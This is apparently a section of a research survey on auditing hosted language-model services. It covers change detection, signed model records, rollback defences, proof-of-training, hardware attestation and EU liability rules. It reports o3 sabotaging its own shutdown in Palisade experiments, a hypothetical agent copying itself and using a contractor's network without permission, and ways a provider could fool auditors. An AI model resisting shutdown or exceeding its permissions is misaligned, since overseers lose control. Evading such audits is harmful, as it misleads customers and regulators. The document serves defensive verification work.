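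Nobody outside the developer has a trusted reference for the official service itself. An auditor can still compare the service with its own past. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a prompt consisting of the letter "x", ask for one token, and record the log-probabilities that the service reports for the likeliest tokens. These numbers fluctuate between identical requests, so the researchers compare averages over two periods:

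S = average over tokens of |mean log-probability before − mean log-probability after|

In tests on open-weight models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Checking a service every hour would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the maximum mean discrepancy test.

Frequent checks need a strict threshold. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate, run every hour, would raise about 88 false alarms a year on a service that never changed. Chauvin and colleagues therefore required S to exceed a fixed minimum and to be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They followed 189 endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which also made up most of the sample. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those two said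 it makes changes regularly.

Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter reported log-probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, developed a method that needs only the text. They look for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the likeliest first word of the answer. If g is the gap between the two tokens' scores and T is the temperature, the probability of the leading token, compared with its rival, is

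p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

At a tie, g = 0 and p = 0.5. Suppose a slight change to the weights makes g = 0.05. At temperature 1, p rises only to 0.512, a change that would take thousands of answers to detect. At temperature 0.01, p rises to 0.993, so a service that used to return two words equally often now almost always returns the same one. If the tie remained, the chance of getting three identical answers to a prompt would be 1/4, and the chance of getting them on all five of an auditor's prompts would be about 1 in 1,000.

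Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but rounding and fluctuating server load make them common in practice. The researchers found at least one suitable prompt for 78% of 131 endpoints. In a separate experiment, set up earlier, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes. On 29 January, the provider redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a newer one with 14 billion. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year.

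Monitoring of this kind also catches accidents. The same paper cites bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone traced them. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. But neither tracking method can distinguish a new model from a new server or show that the service was running the right model on the first day. A regulator could reduce the second problem by recording the baseline during the safety test, and any later alarm would then be a reason to repeat the test.

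### What reasoning summaries reveal

Some services show a short summary of the model's reasoning next to its answer. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether these summaries can be used to identify the model. A classifier trained on ordinary summaries detected 87% of substitutions on mathematics problems, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, but only 52% on general questions. It detected no substitutions for at least one pair of models.

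Their own method, SumMark, adds a deliberate signal and needs the provider's cooperation. It resembles the green-token fingerprint that Gloaguen and colleagues trained into answers to French prompts, but each model gets its own secret set of tokens, about 30% of the vocabulary. Before launch, a trusted auditor trains a small LoRA adapter that makes the model favour its set when it writes summaries. Later the auditor checks whether a summary contains about as many of those tokens as genuine summaries of the same length.

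In tests on four models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, half the summaries came from substitutes. The method detected an average of 97.5% to 100% of these, depending on the subject. The signal survived deleted words and reordered sentences. Translating the summaries into another language and back reduced detection to 79% on average and 57% in the worst case. A provider could also train a substitute on genuine summaries to imitate the signal, which fooled the auditor up to 63% of the time.

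A valid summary authenticates only the model that wrote the summary, so a provider could have the genuine model write it and a cheaper one write the answer. SumMark also defines a model by its family and size, and an adapter made for one checkpoint would probably load onto an earlier checkpoint of the same model. The experiments do not test that case, so they do not show that SumMark would detect a rollback.

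### Providers that recognise a test

A dishonest provider can send suspected test requests to the genuine model and everything else to the substitute. Repeated requests to continue a Wikipedia passage are easy to spot, and so is a prompt consisting of the letter "x". Zhu and colleagues therefore use each prompt once and take their prompts from real conversations. They did not test their method against a provider that knows exactly how it works. Such a provider could use the genuine model wherever the substitute's answer would have an unusual rank.

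Wang and colleagues tried to make a substitute pass the test by fine-tuning a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights to copy the tool choices of one with 7 billion on 48 tasks. The test no longer distinguished the two models on those tasks, but it still did on 12 new ones (p = 0.013). Auditors can therefore keep some tasks private and replace them regularly. Instructing the substitute to imitate the genuine model, even with examples of its choices, did not make it pass.

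A provider can also make monitoring harder without faking any answers. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, possibly for reasons unrelated to monitoring. This made the one-token check impossible there, but the check remained possible on OpenAI's own API.

Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one. *Real Money, Fake Models* warns that a pass on the maximum mean discrepancy test does not certify a service, because the test covers only the answers the auditor sampled. If a provider recognised every test request and answered it with the genuine model, no analysis of those answers could reveal what other customers get. Detecting this kind of evasion would take evidence from the machines that run the model.

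## Signed records, proofs of training and hardware attestation

A machine can report which model it is running, but the report helps an auditor only if the auditor knows which weights to expect. The developer has to provide that information by keeping records as it trains and releases each version, and by making those records hard to falsify later.

### From a hash to a record of descent

The basic record is a cryptographic hash. A function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one weight among billions gives a completely different one. The function is also designed to make it infeasible to construct two files with the same hash. An evaluator who records the hash of a tested model can therefore check later whether a file holds exactly the same weights. But hashes can't show that two different files hold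 related models. A 4-bit copy has a different hash from its original, and so does an exact copy of the weights saved in another file format.

A digital signature ties the hash to a signer. The developer signs with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature. A released model usually consists of several files, which can be signed as a unit using OpenSSF Model Signing, a format from the Open Source Security Foundation. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a list of every file's hash, with one signature over the whole list. The check fails if someone combines the weights of one version with the settings of another. A developer who keeps a penalty in a separate LoRA file should put that file on the same list, so that customers notice if it is missing.

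The key also has to belong to the right party. The format accepts anything from a company's own certificates to a bare key, which doesn't identify its owner. Sigstore, a public signing service, links each signature to an account the signer already has, such as an email address. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives a command that checks a model's signature against both the claimed identity and the service that confirmed it.

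Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) says that checking a model's signature confirms that the model is exactly what its creators intended. That is true only if they signed the right files. Rio de Janeiro's city government said its staff had uploaded a merged model by mistake, and a signature added at upload would still have been valid. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) recommend signing during training and checking the signature at upload, which could have caught Rio's mistake, and again at deployment and when the model becomes an input to another.

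Recording a signature in a public log shows that the signed model file existed by a certain date, but not when the developer trained the model. Sigstore keeps such a log, which anyone can read. The log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash covers the whole log. To show that one entry is among a billion, the operator supplies only about 30 hashes, because 2³⁰ is about a billion. The operator can add entries, but altering an old one would change the top hash, and outside monitors keep copies of that hash and can detect the change.

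A lineage record links the hash of a model's weights before a change to the hash after it. For example, a signed record can link h₀, the hash before a penalty, to h₁, the hash after it, with refusal training listed as the change. If a company serves a model with hash h₂ and no record leads to that hash, the auditor knows that someone changed the weights without recording it.

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program, and two standards for these lists now cover AI models. CycloneDX has a "pedigree" section for a component's ancestors, descendants and variants, and a model card that describes how developers trained and tested a model. SPDX 3.0 has a profile for AI models and can link a model to its training data. Sharif points out in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that both formats document lineage without any cryptographic check.

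A developer can sign the bill itself. The signature shows who claimed the parentage but not whether the claim is true. A signed claim is still better than the parent field on Hugging Face, which Bin Adil and Aamir describe as optional and unverified. The foundation is working with the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, to add training data sources, hardware and version numbers to signed records. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) sets out the coalition's plans for these tamper-proof records.

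### Why a valid signature does not stop a rollback

Suppose a developer has signed versions 2 and 3 of a model, but only version 3 carries a penalty against dangerous advice. An attacker who controls a download site offers version 2 to a customer who wants the latest model. The hashes match the list, the signature is genuine, and the log contains the entry, because the files are exactly what the developer released as version 2. Maruseac and colleagues mention the model version only among details they hope to add to the format later. Even a signed version number would not prevent this unless the customer's software checked it against the version the customer expects.

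Software distributors have the same problem, since an old release may contain a security hole that a newer one fixed. The Update Framework, an open specification for secure updates, uses signed records that are separate from the files. Each record has a version number and an expiry date, and gives the hashes of the current files either directly or through other records. The customer's software stores the highest version number it has accepted and rejects any record with a lower one.

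In a simplified example, the developer signs record 2 on 1 June. It lists version 2 of the model and expires at the end of 8 June. On 5 June the developer signs record 3, which lists version 3 and expires a week later. The attacker then offers record 2 with the old model.

| Customer | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Has already accepted record 3 | 7 June | Rejects record 2 because its number is too low |
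| New, with no stored number | 7 June | Accepts record 2 and installs the model without the penalty |
| New, with no stored number | 9 June | Rejects record 2 because it has expired |

New customers are exposed from the release of version 3 until record 2 expires. Records that last one day would shorten this period, but the developer would have to sign a new one every day, and a failure of the signing service would soon block all installations. The Update Framework uses a separate key for the frequent signing. This key can't approve new files, so someone who steals it can't use it to pass off their own model as the developer's.

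Expiry dates require a reliable clock. A version check relies on a stored number, which goes back to 2 if someone restores the customer's whole machine from a backup made before 5 June. The number therefore has to be kept somewhere the restore can't change, like the service's list of used permissions in the agent experiment by Zheng and colleagues.

Revocation withdraws trust before the expiry date. If the developer revokes the key that signed version 2, and the same key signed version 3, the developer has to sign version 3 again with a new key. A list of withdrawn hashes is more precise because it can withdraw version 2 alone, but an attacker may be able to stop customers from receiving the list, so it needs an expiry date too.

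None of this prevents a developer from rolling back its own model. The developer can sign a record 4 that lists the hash of version 2, and customers' software will accept it. This is useful when an update goes wrong, as with GPT-4o. If the records are in a public log, a regulator can see that the same hash appears in records 2 and 4 and conclude that the penalty is gone.

### Proving how the weights came about

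A developer can sign a record of training that never took place. Proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, lets a verifier repeat parts of the training. The developer saves a checkpoint every k steps and logs the order of the training examples, their hashes, and settings such as the learning rate. The verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the next k steps on the same examples, and accepts the result if

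‖W′ − W‖ ≤ δ

W is the next checkpoint in the log, W′ is the verifier's own result, and δ allows for differences in how processors round numbers. Repeating all the training would take as much computation as the original run. Jia and colleagues therefore check only the largest updates in each pass through the data, because they expect a forged history to contain an unusually large update.

The main burden on the developer is storage. For a model with 8 billion weights at 16 bits each, a checkpoint takes 16 gigabytes and 1,000 checkpoints take 16 terabytes. Repeating the training exactly usually also requires saving the running averages that the training software keeps, which can take more space than the weights.

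The verifier's cost depends on how much it checks. Suppose it picks stretches of training at random, and 10 out of 1,000 are false. Repeating 50 of them costs 5% of the original computing and finds at least one false stretch with a probability of about

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

If only one stretch is false, the probability is 5%.

Forgers can also exploit the tolerance δ. In 2022 Rui Zhang and colleagues produced false proofs with much less computation than training takes. They invented a path of checkpoints leading to weights they already had, then adjusted the supposed training examples until rerunning each stretch of training gave weights within δ of the next checkpoint. Fang and colleagues, who include several of the method's inventors, found further weaknesses in 2023. They argued that nobody could yet prove the method secure without a better theory of how training behaves.

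Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed proof-of-training-data in 2023 to establish which data produced a model. The developer hands over a transcript with the data, code, settings and checkpoints. Before training begins, it must also commit to its random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the data. This prevents it from searching afterwards for starting weights that fit a false training history.

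Like the training-order test of descent, the verifier's next check relies on models' slightly better memory for recent examples. For an example x between two checkpoints, the verifier computes

m(x) = error on x before − error on x after

If the developer trained on x in that stretch, m(x) should on average be larger than for similar examples from elsewhere. Checking this only requires running the model on a sample of the data, which takes much less compute than repeating the training. When combined with repeating some stretches of the training, these checks caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time.

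A verifier can still miss a small amount of added data. The 100 harmless examples that weakened refusals in Guo and colleagues' experiment would go unnoticed among the billions in a full training run. A verifier should therefore repeat the end of training in full, from the last stage of the penalty to the released weights. This takes little compute because such stages are short, and it rules out an unrecorded fine-tune after the penalty.

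Both methods also require the developer to show someone its data and code, which few companies will do for an outsider. Even a perfect proof shows only that the training happened, not that the penalty worked. In one of Coursey and colleagues' experiments, the training code included a penalty that apparently had no effect on the robot, and a proof of that training would still have been valid.

### Attesting a running model

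The records described so far concern files. Hardware attestation concerns what a particular machine is running, so it can address the provider who answers test requests with the genuine model and other requests with a cheaper one. Recent server processors from Intel and AMD, and Nvidia's AI chips since the H100, can run software in a protected area that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. A check of a model running there would go as follows:

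1. The customer's software sends a random number, so that the machine can't reply with an old report.
2. The hardware hashes the protected software as it starts, and that software hashes the weights as it loads them.
3. The processor signs a report containing the random number, the hashes and a newly made public key. It signs with a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer.
4. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of approved software and weights.
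5. It encrypts its requests so that only the holder of the new key, which never leaves the protected area, can read them.

Without the last step, a provider could attest one machine and answer requests from another. The fourth step works only if someone has inspected the approved software, because that software could load and hash the right weights and then pass every request to a different model.

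The check of the weights requires an exact match, so the auditor has to decide in advance which variants to allow. A 4-bit copy needs its own approved hash, which it should get only after that copy is tested. Version 2 also has to come off the approved list when version 3 replaces it, or attestation will confirm a rollback to version 2 as genuine. The protected software's saved data also needs protection. Zheng and colleagues compare deliberately rewinding an agent to attacks that restart protected software from an old state. Some systems defend against these attacks with a counter that can only go up.

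The operator's physical access to the machine is a more basic weakness. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that taps the connection between a server's processor and its memory. It recovered secret keys, in some cases including those that sign attestation reports, from fully updated Intel and AMD machines. With such a signing key, a provider could produce valid reports for a model it isn't running. Attestation is better evidence when the provider rents its machines from a data centre with nothing to gain from false reports.

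A sound report shows that W₁ is running, but not that its penalty works. A system prompt or a filter outside the measured software can change the answers without changing any hash in the report. An auditor can require the provider to have the hardware measure both.

Attestation is also of limited use for tracing past answers. Sharif finds no production system that signs each answer in a way that ties it to a particular model version and its training data. A customer who complains about a dangerous answer from last month may have no proof of which weights produced it.

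### Who answers for a modified model

Records can show who changed a model, but any duties that follow depend on the law. The European Union's AI Act puts most duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", who develops a model and places it on the market. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission (2025) says this happens only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

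As an indicative criterion, the modifier has to use more than a third of the computing that went into training the original model. A modifier who can't find out or estimate that figure uses a fixed threshold:

- For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²².

Models with systemic risk are roughly the most capable ones, and the Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

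The rule appears to be unchanged. The Act's 2026 amendments, as listed in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), mostly concern high-risk systems, content labelling and banned uses. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* summarises newer answers from the EU's AI Office, which add that duties may shift depending on how much a model is modified and who controls the resulting system. The guidelines themselves suggest that control of the weights may matter when a customer fine-tunes a model through an online service. In that case, the original company may count as having made the change.

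The threshold is far above the amount of training that can erase a penalty. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the amount of data, so for full fine-tuning of the same model, the threshold is about a third of the original data. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so the threshold is near 5 trillion. If the 100 examples that undid the model's refusals in Guo and colleagues' experiment had 100 tokens each, and the model saw each example ten times, it trained on 100,000 tokens, and the threshold is 50 million times higher.

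The European Commission deliberately chose a high threshold. Its *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, so that most developers can build on existing models without heavy regulation. A regulator could still argue that removing the safeguards from a very capable model significantly changes its systemic risk, regardless of how much computing that takes. The guidelines call the threshold indicative, and they aren't legally binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

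A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification, including any new training data. This is in effect a legally required lineage record, but the great majority of fine-tuners don't have to keep one. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier also has to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, manage its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

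Someone whose changes to a model fall below the threshold may still have duties as the provider of an AI system built on it. The Commission doesn't accept planned or existing mitigations as a reason to exclude the original developer's model from the stricter class, so the classification doesn't depend on whether a training-time penalty lasts.

The Commission can request information, evaluate models, order a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

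### Copied agents and accountable owners

The AI Act's duties don't determine who is liable when a modified model harms someone. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, asks how a court could blame a model's creator after others have fine-tuned it or merged it with someone else's model, and expects a period without a legal answer. Some legal scholars would also impose sanctions on AI agents themselves, which act on their own for long stretches.

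In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that copying makes it hard to identify which AI is responsible for an action. They imagine that in 2030 someone asks a Claude agent to improve a home internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and brings in models from other companies, and together they end up using a defence contractor's network without permission. When investigators arrive three months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say which one decided to use the network.

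The law would need two kinds of identification. "Thin" identity links an AI's action to a person or company. "Thick" identity separates AI agents from one another by their goals, so that a sanction reaches the agent whose goals led to the harm. The paper illustrates the need for thick identity with identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame for whatever either of them does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as one of them succeeds, the law has to punish both.

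Copies of an AI could share one goal or each have their own. If 17 copies share a goal, shutting down the guilty one leaves 16 to pursue it. If their goals differ, a sanction on one gives the others little reason to behave differently. A hash of the weights can't show which case applies, because copies with identical weights may have different instructions and memories. An agent may also keep its goals and memories after an update to its weights, even though the update changes its hash.

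Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the prompt asked it to let "the machine" be shut down instead of itself. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told that no other copy existed. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models treat their copies' survival as partly their own, but the changes in wording may have affected the models in other ways.

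The proposed solution is an "A-corp", a company that AIs run and people own. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and its owners would have to identify themselves publicly. An AI manager would hold the company's digital key and give other agents limited permissions, such as to spend up to $100. Each action would carry a signature that investigators could trace through these permissions to the company and its owners. The law would treat anything done with the company's credentials as the company's act, so a court would not have to decide how many agents took part.

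Charging a penalty to a model's owner has an advantage over training it into the model, because changing or copying the model doesn't undo the owner's loss. Suppose an A-corp has $1 million and pays $200,000 for harm its agents caused. It still has only $800,000 after it restores the agents' earlier weights or makes copies of them. Fine-tuning can remove a habit that training put into the weights, but the A-corp would still owe any damages it hadn't paid. Paying for harm also gives the owner a reason to check that the penalties trained into the model work, and to keep them working.

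Many scholars would hold only humans responsible. Jack Balkin, whom Arbel and colleagues quote, says the key question is how to divide rights and duties among people. Arbel and colleagues reply that owners often can't foresee or monitor what an agent does, just as a shop can't prevent every crime by an employee, so the law also needs a way to influence the agent itself. Lynn LoPucki argues for banning companies run by algorithms because they would mostly be useful for crime.

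On 29 May 2026 Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to allow companies run entirely by AI agents. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that legal personhood would give AI a master key to the financial, economic and political system. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), by the same three authors, responds that agents are entering those systems anyway, and that registration would make them answerable. But it criticizes the bill for not requiring digital keys or disclosure of owners, since a victim may not be able to find the company to sue without them. Werbach's *Agents, Inc* proposes a similar register of AI agents, with limited liability for those who register.

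The prediction that A-corps would influence the AIs themselves assumes that agents will protect the company's money because they need it for their goals, and that badly run companies will fail. The case for an identifiable owner depends instead on the owner having something to lose. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners normally lose only what they have invested. A company with $1,000 could then cause $1 million of harm and leave the victim almost unpaid. Courts can make owners pay more if they gave the company too little capital, mixed its money with their own or used it to hide fraud, but the victim has to sue and win. Requiring minimum capital or insurance would put the money in place before the harm occurs.
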